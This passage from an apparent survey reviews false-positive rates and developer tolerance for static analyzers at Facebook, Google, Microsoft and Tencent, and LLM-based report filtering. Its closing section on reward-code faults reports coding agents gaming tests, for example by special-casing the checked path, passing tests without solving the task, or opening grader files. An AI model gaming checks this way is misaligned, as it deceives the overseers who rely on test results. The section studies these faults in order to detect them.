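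The subtraction is only approximate. If developers fix 70 per cent of the true reports and none of the false ones, a fix rate of 50 per cent means that 50/70, or 71 per cent, of the reports are true and 29 per cent are false. If they fix only 60 per cent of the true ones, which is plausible because races often originate in other people's code, the false share is 17 per cent. Nobody measured what percentage of true race reports developers fix. Blackshear and colleagues also examined samples of ignored reports and again arrived at a false share of around 20 per cent, but they call the actual rate "un-knowable" in practice, since programmers and reviewers sometimes cannot decide whether a report is true even after hours of inspection.

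They know of three races that RacerD missed during the News Feed conversion, all caused by programming errors in RacerD that they later corrected. Someone reported another miss, but RacerD had flagged the fault and the developer had misunderstood the warning. Three is surprisingly few, but the count is weak evidence about recall. Facebook's *Open sourcing RacerD* notes that concurrency errors are difficult to reproduce even after somebody has observed them, so others may have gone unnoticed.

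A small comparison with Chord, a research tool designed to prove the absence of races, gives more direct evidence. On a 1,309-line program for downloading web pages, Chord made 30 reports, 6 of them true. RacerD made 9, all of them true, including Chord's 6. RacerD's own builders judged which reports were true.

### Incorrectness logic and Pulse

RacerD began as an attempt at proof and became a bug finder. Developers also used Infer as a whole to find bugs, although its summaries came from a logic for proving that a procedure is safe. A failed proof may mean that the code has a fault, or only that the analyzer could not complete the proof. Infer used rules of thumb, refined with developers' feedback, to decide which failed proofs to report.

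O'Hearn proposed incorrectness logic in 2019 as a foundation for finding faults. Let post(*C*, *P*) be the set of states that a program *C* can reach from the starting states *P*. The two kinds of logic approximate this set from opposite sides:

- To prove safety, an analyzer computes a set *Q* with post(*C*, *P*) ⊆ *Q*. It may include impossible states but must not leave out a possible one.
- To prove that a fault exists, it computes a set *Q* with *Q* ⊆ post(*C*, *P*). It may leave out possible states but must not include an impossible one.

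Suppose that a variable x is 0 after one branch of a program and 10 after the other. An analyzer that keeps the range 0 to 10 raises a false alarm if the next line divides by x − 5. An analyzer based on incorrectness logic raises no alarm, because it doesn't include 5 among the possible values of x. It may also drop the first branch to save time and keep only x = 10. If the program then divides by x − 10, the analyzer's report of a division by zero is certain to be true. But if the program divides by x instead, the analyzer misses the fault, because it dropped the branch on which x is 0.

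Dropping paths can make an analyzer much faster while missing few issues. O'Hearn describes a test of Pulse, an analyzer within Infer that uses this approach, on a C++ codebase of several hundred thousand lines. With a limit of 20 alternatives at each point, Pulse found 97 per cent of the issues it found with a limit of 50, and it ran 2.75 times as fast.

A provable fault is not always worth reporting. A function that writes to whatever memory its argument points to will crash if the argument is null, but perhaps no caller passes null. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, call this a latent error. They call an error manifest if it can occur regardless of how other code calls the function. Their research tool, Pulse-X, reports mostly manifest errors. It stores latent errors in its summaries, and reports a manifest error if it later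 finds a caller that always passes null.

They prove that a manifest error in a complete program is real unless the program never uses the function containing it. The guarantee covers their mathematical model, and the tool produced some false positives where it lacked information about the code being called. It also found 15 new faults in OpenSSL that the maintainers confirmed and fixed. One maintainer initially rejected a report because he was thinking of a different function with the same name. He accepted it after the steps listed in the report showed which function the program called.

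Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, added a slightly relaxed version of this rule to Pulse. According to Le and colleagues, the relaxed rule removed enough false positives for the company to turn on Pulse's null-pointer checks in production. Developers fixed over 80 per cent of the resulting reports, but there were only tens of them, so the improvement over the original 70 per cent is uncertain, especially as Facebook had already reported a fix rate of around 80 per cent when it publicly released Infer in 2015.

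*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested Infer's releases from 2021, 2024 and May 2026, and two other analyzers, on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired versions of open-source C and C++ code. None of the tools separated the two groups much better than chance. The probability that a vulnerable version received more reports than a repaired one, counting ties as half, was between 0.495 and 0.526. Infer's 2024 release scored better than its 2026 release. Infer's poor result is partly due to the difficulty of running it on unfamiliar projects, since thousands of its runs captured no code or failed to capture it and still counted as clean results.

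Meta's fix rates do not contradict these findings, because developers may fix most of what Infer reports while it misses most vulnerabilities.

### How Zoncolan decides who sees a report

Zoncolan looks for security and privacy faults in Facebook's website code, which had over 100 million lines in 2019. It traces data that an attacker could control to operations where that data could do harm. In one example, a page inserts a member's identifier into the address where a form sends its data. An attacker can replace the identifier with a path to the account-deletion function, so that a user who submits the form deletes their own account.

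Facebook's security engineers gave Zoncolan's developers a list of severe past faults, and the developers asked how static analysis could have caught each one. The developers still add rules this way when a security engineer discovers a new kind of vulnerability. Zoncolan analyzes the whole codebase in less than 30 minutes and also checks every code change.

A report can go to one of three places, depending on how reliable that category of report has proved to be:

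1. If reports in the category are nearly always right, Zoncolan comments directly on the code change. The comment explains how an attacker could exploit the fault and refers to past incidents.
2. If a new report needs an expert's judgment, it goes to the security engineer on call. The engineer can block the change and help its author to write a safe version.
3. All other reports go to a list for security specialists once the change is part of the codebase. The specialists can filter it by project, by the source of the data or by the length of the path, and they ask the product team to fix the faults they confirm.

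A new category starts on the specialists' list. When the specialists find a false alarm, they explain the mistake to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the rule. After extensive testing, the team may promote the category to code review, often with an extra filter such as a limit on the length of the path. About a third of the categories had reached code review by 2019. Google disables a check in code review if too many developers dislike it, whereas Facebook can keep a noisy security check running and show its reports to fewer people.

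During one six-month period, the checks on code changes led to fixes for 211 severe faults, and the list for the whole codebase led to 122. The checks on code changes caught most of these faults before they entered the codebase, even though only a third of the categories ran at that stage. Zoncolan found 43.3 per cent of the severe security faults that Facebook knew of, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers who reported faults for a reward. The total excludes faults that nobody found, so the percentage does not measure Zoncolan's recall.

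*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* gives an action rate close to 80 per cent in one passage and above 80 per cent in another. The share of reports that led to a fix may be lower, because an action on a report from the specialists' list can be a request to the product team, and the article does not say whether the team always followed such requests. It also doesn't explain how the calculation treated reports that no specialist had yet opened.

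The count of about 11 missed faults is also narrow, because it includes only vulnerabilities that people found by other means and that belonged to a category Zoncolan already covered. Facebook's engineers acknowledge these limits and make no claims about false positive or false negative rates. They track actions and observed misses because they can count those.

Facebook's engineers accept more false alarms for security faults than for crashes, and more for crashes than for style problems. A missed style problem does almost no harm, but a missed vulnerability can expose many users' data before anyone notices. Avoiding such misses makes the analysis less precise. When Zoncolan cannot determine which of several methods a line will call, it follows all of them, including some that the line could never call. These reports go mostly to security specialists, whose job is to examine doubtful cases,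 so the extra reports do not frustrate ordinary developers.

A crash that requires an unusual sequence of inputs may hardly ever happen to ordinary users, but an attacker will search for that sequence. Faults in reward code are closer to security vulnerabilities than to ordinary crashes in this respect, because training reinforces any exploit the agent happens to find.

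## Independent studies: surveys, triage records and filtering experiments

Nearly all the figures so far come from people who built the tools they describe. Other researchers have asked developers how many false alarms they would accept, followed real reports through years of project history, and tested ways to filter reports before anyone reads them.

### What twenty developers complained about

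For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for about 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen worked at a large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. The developers talked about analyzers they had used, thought aloud while working with one (often FindBugs), and suggested a better design.

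Of the 20 people, 19 complained that reports were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to customize, 15 that the tools did not fit the way developers work, and 14 about the tools' output. Complaints about output included long lists and confusing layouts as well as false positives, so fewer than 14 may have objected to false positives. Some said they would mind false positives less if the tools presented their results better.

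This agrees with the experience of Coverity's and Google's builders, who saw developers reject correct reports they had misread. The paper gives no figure for an acceptable share of false reports, so the interviews cannot confirm any builder's threshold. All 20 developers had used analyzers before. The interviewers also explained their research goals first, and Johnson and colleagues admit this may have prompted some of the answers.

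One developer wanted to mark warnings as more than true or false, so that he could note when one is harmless now but could become a problem under certain conditions. The false report about the warehouse robot's tilt, which depends on the simulator's 20-degree limit, is an example.

More recent studies count the papers that report a problem rather than the developers who do. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review, found that over two thirds of the papers it covered report false positives as a recurring problem. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), which shares much of that review's text, found that false positives come up in nearly twice as many papers as the next complaint, poor output. The 20 developers, by contrast, complained more about understanding the reports than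 about false positives. The difference may come partly from how each study sorted the complaints. Papers also repeat earlier papers, so counting them partly measures what researchers like to write about.

### The false-positive share that Microsoft developers accept

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (2016), Christakis and Bird invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and received 375 replies. When asked for the largest share of false results they would tolerate, 90 per cent of respondents accepted up to 5 per cent, 47 per cent accepted up to 15 per cent, and only 24 per cent accepted 20 per cent.

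Google's limit of 10 per cent would therefore satisfy between 47 and 90 per cent of these developers, and Coverity's target of 20 per cent about a quarter of them. Christakis and Bird nevertheless advise designers to stay below 15 to 20 per cent, and say that Coverity's builders confirm this aim. The survey answers fit Google's limit better than this advice, because an analyzer with 15 per cent false alarms would already exceed what 53 per cent of respondents tolerate.

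The respondents were less strict about false positives when reducing them meant missing some real faults. Given that choice, 49.3 per cent preferred fewer false positives and 50.7 per cent preferred to catch more real faults. Coverity's builders usually chose fewer false alarms, so about half of these developers would have disagreed with them. Yet when respondents ranked the problems they had met in practice, false positives came third of 15 and missed faults came second from last, probably because most missed faults go unnoticed.

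The effort of dismissing a false alarm also mattered to respondents. Asked when they would be most willing to deal with false positives, 55 per cent chose cases where a false alarm is easy to recognize over cases where the code is critical. A false-alarm rate does not measure this effort, since ten false alarms that take five seconds each to dismiss take less total time than one that takes an hour.

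Only 9 per cent of respondents, about 34 people, had used an analyzer and stopped. Of these, 24 per cent stopped because their team no longer required it, 18 per cent had moved to a team or company that did not use one, and 21 per cent could not find one that suited them, half of them because of their programming language. These answers seem to contradict the builders' belief that false alarms drive users away, but developers can ignore an analyzer without officially abandoning it. One respondent described a team in which many people ignored the analyzer because of its false positives.

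We should treat these survey answers with caution, because people can misjudge what they need. Christakis and Bird also classified 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services. Reliability errors caused 65 per cent of them, but the survey's respondents had ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of fault that an analyzer should find. Developers who misjudge which faults cause them trouble may also misjudge how many false alarms they would tolerate.

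In the survey, 79 per cent of respondents said they would write at least one kind of specification, such as an assertion that a value is never negative, in return for better results. This is encouraging for reward checkers, which need information about what the programmer intended. However, the survey did not test whether respondents would actually write specifications.

### What five projects did with Coverity's reports

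*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* tracks 39,495 reports through the records of five open-source projects that had used Coverity for at least five years: the Linux kernel, the browser Firefox, the file-sharing system Samba, the media player Kodi, and oVirt, which manages virtual machines. The first four use C and C++, and oVirt uses Java.

Developers can mark a report in Coverity's database as a bug, as false, or as intentional, meaning the report is correct but the programmer wanted the code that way. Developers leave many reports unmarked, so the researchers also examined the code's history. They counted a report as fixed if it disappeared after someone changed the file it pointed to, unless the change deleted the file or suppressed the report.

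| Project | Reports | Fixed | Marked false | Marked intentional | Still present | Median days to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 17,133 | 36.7% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 26.4% | 245 |
| Firefox | 12,945 | 48.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 9.7% | 124 |
| Samba | 4,186 | 27.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 21.6% | 39.5 |
| Kodi | 2,325 | 49.5% | 3.6% | 13.7% | 16.0% | 36 |
| oVirt | 2,906 | 31.3% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 96 |

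Most of the remaining reports disappeared for reasons the researchers could not determine, possibly an update of Coverity or a change in another file. These reports made up 45 per cent of Samba's reports and between 12 and 24 per cent in the other projects.

Developers marked only 15 per cent of the reports in Linux and 57 per cent in oVirt, so the low percentages in the "marked false" column do not show that Coverity was nearly always right. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of unwelcome reports under three definitions. The first two columns cover only reports that developers fixed or dismissed. The last covers all reports except those the researchers considered too recent to judge.

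| Project | Marked false | Marked false or intentional | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 10% | 20% | 63% |
| Firefox | 12% | 24% | 52% |
| Samba | 8% | 13% | 73% |
| Kodi | 5% | 26% | 50% |
| oVirt | 54% | 62% | 69% |

By the first definition, the four C and C++ projects are well below the 20 per cent that Coverity's builders aimed for, which supports their claim. The last column is closest to Google's effective false positives, and all five projects are at or above 50 per cent there. That column probably overstates the problem, since some of the unexplained disappearances must have been fixes. If all of Samba's unexplained disappearances were fixes, its share would fall from 73 to 28 per cent.

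The study compares its median fix rate of 36.7 per cent with a rate of about 95 per cent at Google, and concludes that Coverity falls far short of the ideal. However, Google's figure is based on button clicks. For AutoCommenter, Google's researchers instead used code changes, and estimated that developers resolved 40 per cent of its comments. The gap between Google and the open-source projects may therefore be due more to how fixes were counted than to the tools.

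Much of the noise in oVirt came from two checkers. One reported null pointers 700 times, and developers fixed 10.9 per cent of those reports. The other reported useless function calls 494 times, and they fixed 1.6 per cent. Switching off both would have removed 41 per cent of oVirt's reports and lost about 84 of its 905 fixes. oVirt's developers told the researchers they never switched off a checker. These findings support Google's practice of judging each analyzer separately, and they match the most common complaint in the Microsoft survey, that the wrong checks are on by default.

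Developers took months to make fixes that were usually small, with a median of four changed lines in the affected file. At Facebook, developers fixed most reports while the change was still under review. The delay is consistent with Facebook's explanation of why batch reports fail, but the projects differ in too many other ways to attribute the delay to the timing of the reports alone.

In four of the five projects, Coverity's severity ratings had no measurable effect on how soon developers fixed a report. The developers' own judgment did make a difference, since in Linux, Firefox and Kodi they fixed reports they had marked as bugs sooner than other reports, with a median of two days in Kodi. In Samba, they took longer to fix the reports they had marked as bugs. Coverity's builders had admitted that nobody had a good way to pick out the faults that matter most to users, and nothing in these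 records suggests that the company had since found one.

### How reliable the fix rates are

The study may overstate the number of fixes, because a change to the right file at the right time may have nothing to do with the report. The researchers could trace 5,908 of the 15,439 fixed reports to a single code change. They read 125 of these changes, 25 from each project, and the developer's description confirmed the fix in 91 cases, but in only 12 of the 25 for Firefox. The study may also miss some fixes, because it doesn't count faults that developers fix by editing a different file.

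The researchers also removed four bursts of reports, 31,912 in total, that would have distorted the results. The largest was 18,016 parse errors in Linux in November 2016, all of which disappeared in the next run on the same day. That is more than the 17,133 reports the study counts for Linux over nearly seven years. A buggy Coverity update caused one of the Firefox bursts. A false-positive share averaged over several years would not reveal days like these, when almost everything on a user's list would have been noise.

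### Stated tolerance and actual behavior

oVirt's developers dismissed as false more than half of the reports that they either fixed or dismissed. Only a quarter of the Microsoft respondents would accept even 20 per cent, and Coverity's builders expected trouble above 30. Yet oVirt kept using Coverity for almost six years, and its developers marked a larger share of their reports than those of any other project in the study.

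Tencent is a more extreme case. In the dataset from *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, 76 per cent of the reports are false, but the researchers left out many false reports because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. With those included, more than 90 per cent of the analyzer's reports were false. Tencent's developers read every report anyway, because the analyzer checks each code change before it can enter the codebase. If a developer considers a report false, a second person reviews it.

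Neither case refutes the builders' thresholds. The Coverity study included only projects that had stayed with the tool for at least five years, so it could not find any that had left because of false alarms. Tencent's developers must read the reports, whereas the builders' thresholds apply to people who can reject a tool, as Coverity's potential customers and Google's engineers could. A company that makes reading compulsory can exceed these thresholds, but its developers then spend more working time on false alarms. At a false-positive share of 90 per cent and 10 to 20 minutes per report, Tencent's developers spend 100 to 200 minutes reading reports for each real fault.

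Tolerance for false positives may also change over time. O'Callahan recalls that when he was a graduate student, conventional wisdom held that nobody would use an analyzer with many false positives. By 2017 he thought developers in some fields had become more willing to accept them. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the wide range of false-positive shares that people have accepted in practice.

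### Ranking and learned classifiers

If developers reject an analyzer's reports, its builders can add a step that sorts or removes reports before anyone sees them. The Stanford researchers behind Coverity ranked reports by a statistical score, and Kremenek and Engler developed this kind of ranking further. Ranking keeps every report, but if the score works, a reader who stops halfway down the list has seen most of the true ones.

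Later researchers trained classifiers on old reports that people had labelled true or false, and some scored very highly. In 2022, Kang and colleagues traced these scores largely to leaked data, which gave the classifiers information about the right answers that they would not have in real use.

The Tencent study tested four older learning-based models trained on public code. One of them, LineVul, classified all 433 reports as false alarms. It was therefore right about the 76 per cent that were false, but it missed all 105 real faults. Another, ReGVD, kept 87 per cent of the real faults but removed only 19 per cent of the false alarms. The researchers did not retrain the models on Tencent's code, so the test shows that they transfer badly, but it does not show how well a classifier trained on a company's own reports would perform.

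### Language models as filters at Tencent

Large language models can read the code and the warning and give a verdict with reasons, so they need no labelled reports from the company. The Tencent researchers tested four models on 433 reports from BkCheck, an analyzer that had examined the company's advertising software between September 2024 and June 2025. All the reports concern null pointers, divisions by zero or accesses outside an array. Tencent's developers and code reviewers had already labelled them. Because the code is private, the answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

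The table gives a selection of the results. The false-positive share was 76 per cent before filtering.

| Method | Model | False alarms removed | True reports lost | False-positive share afterwards | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 72% | $0.015 |
| Simple prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 74% | $0.065 |
| LLM4SA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 14% | 23% | $0.0024 |
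| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 98% | 25% | 7% | $0.020 |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% | 7% | $0.0056 |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% | 17% | $0.12 |

Asking a language model whether a report is true hardly improved the list of reports, because the models rejected real faults along with false alarms. The better methods gave the model more information. LLM4SA gives it hundreds of lines of surrounding code, including the functions that call the suspect function and those it calls. LLM4PFA first uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the fault. The model then looks up the code that affects those conditions and checks whether they can all hold at once. Coverity had used a similar test since 2007, with a mathematical solver instead of a language model.

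With GPT-4o or Qwen-3-Coder, LLM4PFA brought the share of false reports among those remaining below Google's limit of 10 per cent, but it discarded at least a fifth of the real faults. With Claude Opus 4 it discarded fewer real faults, but 17 per cent of the remaining reports were false. According to the study, companies expect a filter to keep at least 90 per cent of the real faults, and neither LLM4SA nor LLM4PFA met that standard with any model. The researchers therefore suggest using the filter to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review, not both.

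Running the most expensive combination on all 433 reports would cost only about 52 dollars, while people would need between 72 and 144 hours to read them. The filter would leave about 111 reports for people to read. Its main drawback is that it would discard about 13 genuine faults, and the study doesn't estimate what those would cost the company.

Results may also be worse elsewhere. At least four of the study's authors had helped to create LLM4PFA, the method that did best. The researchers note that most warnings involved only short pieces of code, because BkCheck does not look far beyond the suspect line. In the cases every method got wrong, the function containing the warning was on average 96 lines longer than in the dataset as a whole, and there were 21 more conditions to consider. Reports that follow a fault through many procedures, as Infer's do, would probably be harder to filter.

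The study counts every verdict by Tencent's reviewers as correct, so by definition they miss no real faults, and we can't use the results to judge whether the filter makes more mistakes than people do. People reading a list that is 90 per cent false might well dismiss some true reports, but nobody counted how many the reviewers dismissed.

### Coding agents and unfamiliar code

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, search a codebase and decide what to read next. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave reports from four static analyzers to three such agents: Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent.

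One of their examples shows why this might help. A program stores text from a user's request under the name "keyB" in a table, and a fixed, harmless word under "keyA". It then reads "keyA" and inserts the word into a system command. Two of the analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, warn that an attacker could control the command, because they do not distinguish between the table's entries. A person can see that the command is safe by reading the three relevant lines.

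The example comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,325 are safe. At least one of the analyzers flagged over 92 per cent of the safe programs. The best combination of agent and model reduced this to 6.3 per cent, but the researchers warn that removing false alarms aggressively can also suppress reports of real vulnerabilities. These figures are false-alarm probabilities, calculated as shares of the safe programs, so they are not comparable with the 7 or 17 per cent at Tencent, which are shares of the remaining reports.

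The benchmark is public, so a model may have learned some of the answers in training. Xiong and Zhang therefore tested SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on C and C++ reports that were newer than the model's training data. The agent recognized 95.5 per cent of the false alarms, compared with 36.4 per cent for the same model with a simple prompt, and 95.5 per cent of the reports it dismissed were false. The improvement came mainly from following the code across several files. This is the best result in any of these studies, but the sample may be small. The percentages match 21 and 8 out of 22 false alarms, though they would also fit a multiple of 22.

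On the OWASP Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did as well or better when run as agents that could explore the code, while a model from DeepSeek did best with a simple prompt.

Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, labelled four sets of warnings themselves so that no model could have memorized the answers. They included a coding standard in the instructions and measured how well three models recognized false alarms, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. The best model's score ranged from 0.52 on one dataset to 0.96 on another. Having models debate a warning, or asking one model several times and taking the most consistent answer, mostly did not help.

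The range of scores is more informative than any single score because it shows that a filter that works on one codebase may be nearly useless on another. The F1 score also gives equal weight to discarding a real fault and keeping a false alarm, although Deshapriya and colleagues consider the first mistake worse.

In all these experiments, the model makes the final decision on whether a report is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) instead uses the static analyzer Frama-C to make that decision. For each warning, GPT-5.5 writes a harness, a small program that supplies the context in which the suspect code runs. Frama-C then checks the code within this harness. If the result is inconclusive, the warning stays on the list. The researchers tried this on 200 warnings about Android device drivers.

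This resembles what the Airbus engineers did by hand when they described sensor ranges to Astrée and copied suspect code into a small program. It carries the same risk, since a harness that leaves out a possible situation may hide a real fault.

### Whether an agent makes more false alarms tolerable

These experiments compare a model's verdicts with labels, so they do not measure whether developers trust a filtered list more or would accept a noisier analyzer behind it. The closest evidence is a remark in the Tencent study's discussion that a model's explanation cut the time people needed to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3, and that even partly wrong explanations helped. But a convincing explanation of why a report is false could also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real fault.

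An agent does not get annoyed and can read a report for a few cents, so its owner can give it far longer lists than people would accept. But the share of false reports among those that then reach people still depends on the share in the original list. When 76 per cent of the original reports were false, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 reduced the share to 17 per cent. If the original share were 90 per cent, as it was before the researchers excluded incomplete records, and the filter worked equally well, it would keep 8.8 of the 10 true reports in every 100 and 5.4 of the 90 false ones. The false share after filtering would then be 38 per cent, above the level at which Coverity's builders expected people to stop reading.

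The filter's mistakes are also harder to notice than an analyzer's false alarms. Google's developers could complain about the bad reports they saw, but developers don't see a true report that a filter has removed. A company would have to check a sample of the discarded reports by hand to estimate how many real faults it is missing.

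## Faults in reward code and the tools that look for them

Nobody appears to have published counts of the reports, false alarms and fixes from a static reward checker in regular use. The evidence on reward code comes from audits that count faulty graders, tests of a few related tools, and one team's account of the faults it repaired while training a language model. Faults in reward code are common, but it is much less clear how many a tool could find by reading the code.

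### Audits of benchmark graders

The best-known counts of faults come from benchmarks, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. A benchmark's grader does the same job as the reward code for a language model.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and writes a code change, which the grader checks with tests the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, in which at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4 per cent of the audited problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so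 a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It chose them because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and problems whose tests reject correct solutions are likely to be in that group. The 82 flawed problems are 16 per cent of the full 500, which is a minimum for the whole benchmark because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Those probably include few tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 usually passed them, but they may include tests that accept wrong ones.

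OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Engineers judged 249 of these broken, while a separate review by coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

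*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of the whole set, gives a lower figure of 15 to 24 per cent. That range covers only tasks that cannot be solved because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass. Its engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, and its agents in 4.1 per cent. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts would be about 25 and 23 per cent, close to the top of the post's range.

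Faulty grading also affects tasks outside programming. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the organization corrected 135 of the original 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, or 42 per cent in total.

A static analyzer would have missed most of these faults. If the stored answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, the code that compares it with the model's answer can still be correct. A tool would have to understand a task's English description to detect tests that require more than the description specifies. These audits show that graders are often wrong, but they do not show how often graders have faults that an analyzer could detect.

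### Audits of training environments

A training environment combines the tasks, the simulator or computer system in which an agent acts, and the reward code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined code changes from three public collections of training data for coding agents. Each change had passed its task's tests, which had acted as the reward.

For each change, a language model wrote a script that ran the changed code and the project's own fix on the same inputs. If the results differed on a case mentioned in the task description, other models judged whether the change was wrong.

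| Collection | Rewarded changes checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |

One of the wrong changes contained a special case for the exact path that the test would check. No person labelled any of these changes, and three model reviews of the SWE-smith sample gave shares from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. The first two samples leave out changes identical to the project's own fix, so the shares among all rewarded changes would be slightly lower.

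The rate is much higher if one counts the tasks that could reward a wrong answer, rather than the answers that were wrongly rewarded. Rajan asked models to write changes that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving them. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests with a change that behaved differently from the real fix on 22.4 per cent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 per cent, so the rate depends on the model attacking the tests as well as on the tests themselves. Some of the differences in behaviour may be harmless. The rates are 8 and 22 per cent if one counts only differences on cases that the task description mentions.

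Other papers report faults found while building environments. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment whose tasks are broken training configurations. In an early version, the text that came with each task gave away the answer, and a simple keyword rule got a perfect score of 1.000. After this was fixed, the same rule scored 0.296. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), coding agents built 180 environments from research papers, and 79 per cent needed repairs before the project accepted them. The repairs could be to any part of the environment, so the share with faulty reward code may be lower.

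Hand-written rewards for simulators have received less attention. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) reports five faults from a project that assigns electric cars to charging stations, none of which caused an error message. One resembles the warehouse robot's repeatable bonus: the code applied a penalty on every time step instead of once per event. In the worst case, this inflated a count of rejected cars by a factor of about 125.

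Another fault made part of the reward negligible. The code was meant to penalize detours by dividing the distance in meters by 10,000, so a detour of 5,000 meters would reduce the reward by 0.5 points. But for two of the agents, the program had already scaled the distance to a number between 0 and 1. A scaled distance of 0.5 therefore gave a penalty of 0.00005, too small to affect the agent's behavior. An analyzer that tracked units could report this if someone had recorded which variables were in meters. Moumni and colleagues acknowledge that a single project cannot provide a base rate for such faults.

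### What one team repaired during training

An appendix to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training a language model to work in organizations of cooperating agents, is the closest thing to a deployment record. The team audited its 147 environments every one to three days during training. Each audit searched 10,000 to 100,000 recorded attempts for warning signs, such as an agent opening the grader's files or many attempts ending with exactly the same score. The team also rebuilt the results of the three best attempts in each environment and checked what they did.

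Over the whole run, the team made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table lists some of the categories, which overlap. The last column is a rough judgment based on the descriptions of the faults.

| Fault | Environments | Visible in the grader's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the agent contains the answer or hidden test names | 60 | Often |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks, such as swapped arguments or wrong units | 34 | Sometimes |
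| Input that should not be graded ends the attempt | 24 | Often |
| A constant or trivial answer earns much of the score | 16 | Rarely |
| A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing one | 15 | Rarely |
| The agent can find the solution in files, version history or online | 14 | Rarely |
| Poorly designed reward, such as one that grows with the number of tool calls | 11 | Sometimes |

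The most common fault, leaking information about the reference answer or hidden tests to the agent, looks well suited to static analysis. The environment SWE-rebench V2, for example, listed the name and result of each hidden test after every failed attempt. An analyzer could trace the reference answer and hidden tests through the code and report any path to the agent. Facebook's Zoncolan traces attacker-controlled data in a similar way.

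Other faults come from data rather than code. In one environment, agents wrote a graphics driver, and in 93 per cent of the visible tests for compiling small graphics programs, the correct result was a failed compilation. The three best attempts, which scored 0.71 to 0.76, therefore earned most of their points by rejecting every program. The best legitimate driver scored 0.37. The grader's code may have been correct, since the fault was in the mix of test cases.

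The team also audited the environments before training, but it first found many kinds of fault in the agents' attempts rather than in code review. The report does not describe how thorough the earlier review was, so this is limited evidence against checking code in advance. The team confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it, but *Avalon-M1* does not give a false-positive share or the number of findings the team rejected.

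### Existing checkers and what they inspect

The most widely available checkers test whether an environment has the right interface. Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, and Stable-Baselines3, a library of training algorithms, each include a checker called `check_env`. Both checkers run the environment for a few steps and check, for instance, that observations have the declared shape and that the reward is a number. Neither checker appears to have a published precision or recall. On the warehouse robot's reward function, such a check could catch the division by zero only if the motors were off during those steps. It would accept the repeatable bonus, since 10 is a valid reward.

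Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that checks on ranges and invalid numbers would pass a reward that is one step out of date. To find out what does reveal such faults, they corrupted the data passing between an environment and the training program. The best method recorded every step on both sides and compared the two records. It caught the fault in all 585 corrupted runs and raised no alarm in 81 uncorrupted runs. The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, because any corruption in transit must make the two records differ. The comparison can't detect a reward function that computes the wrong number, because both sides then record the same wrong number.

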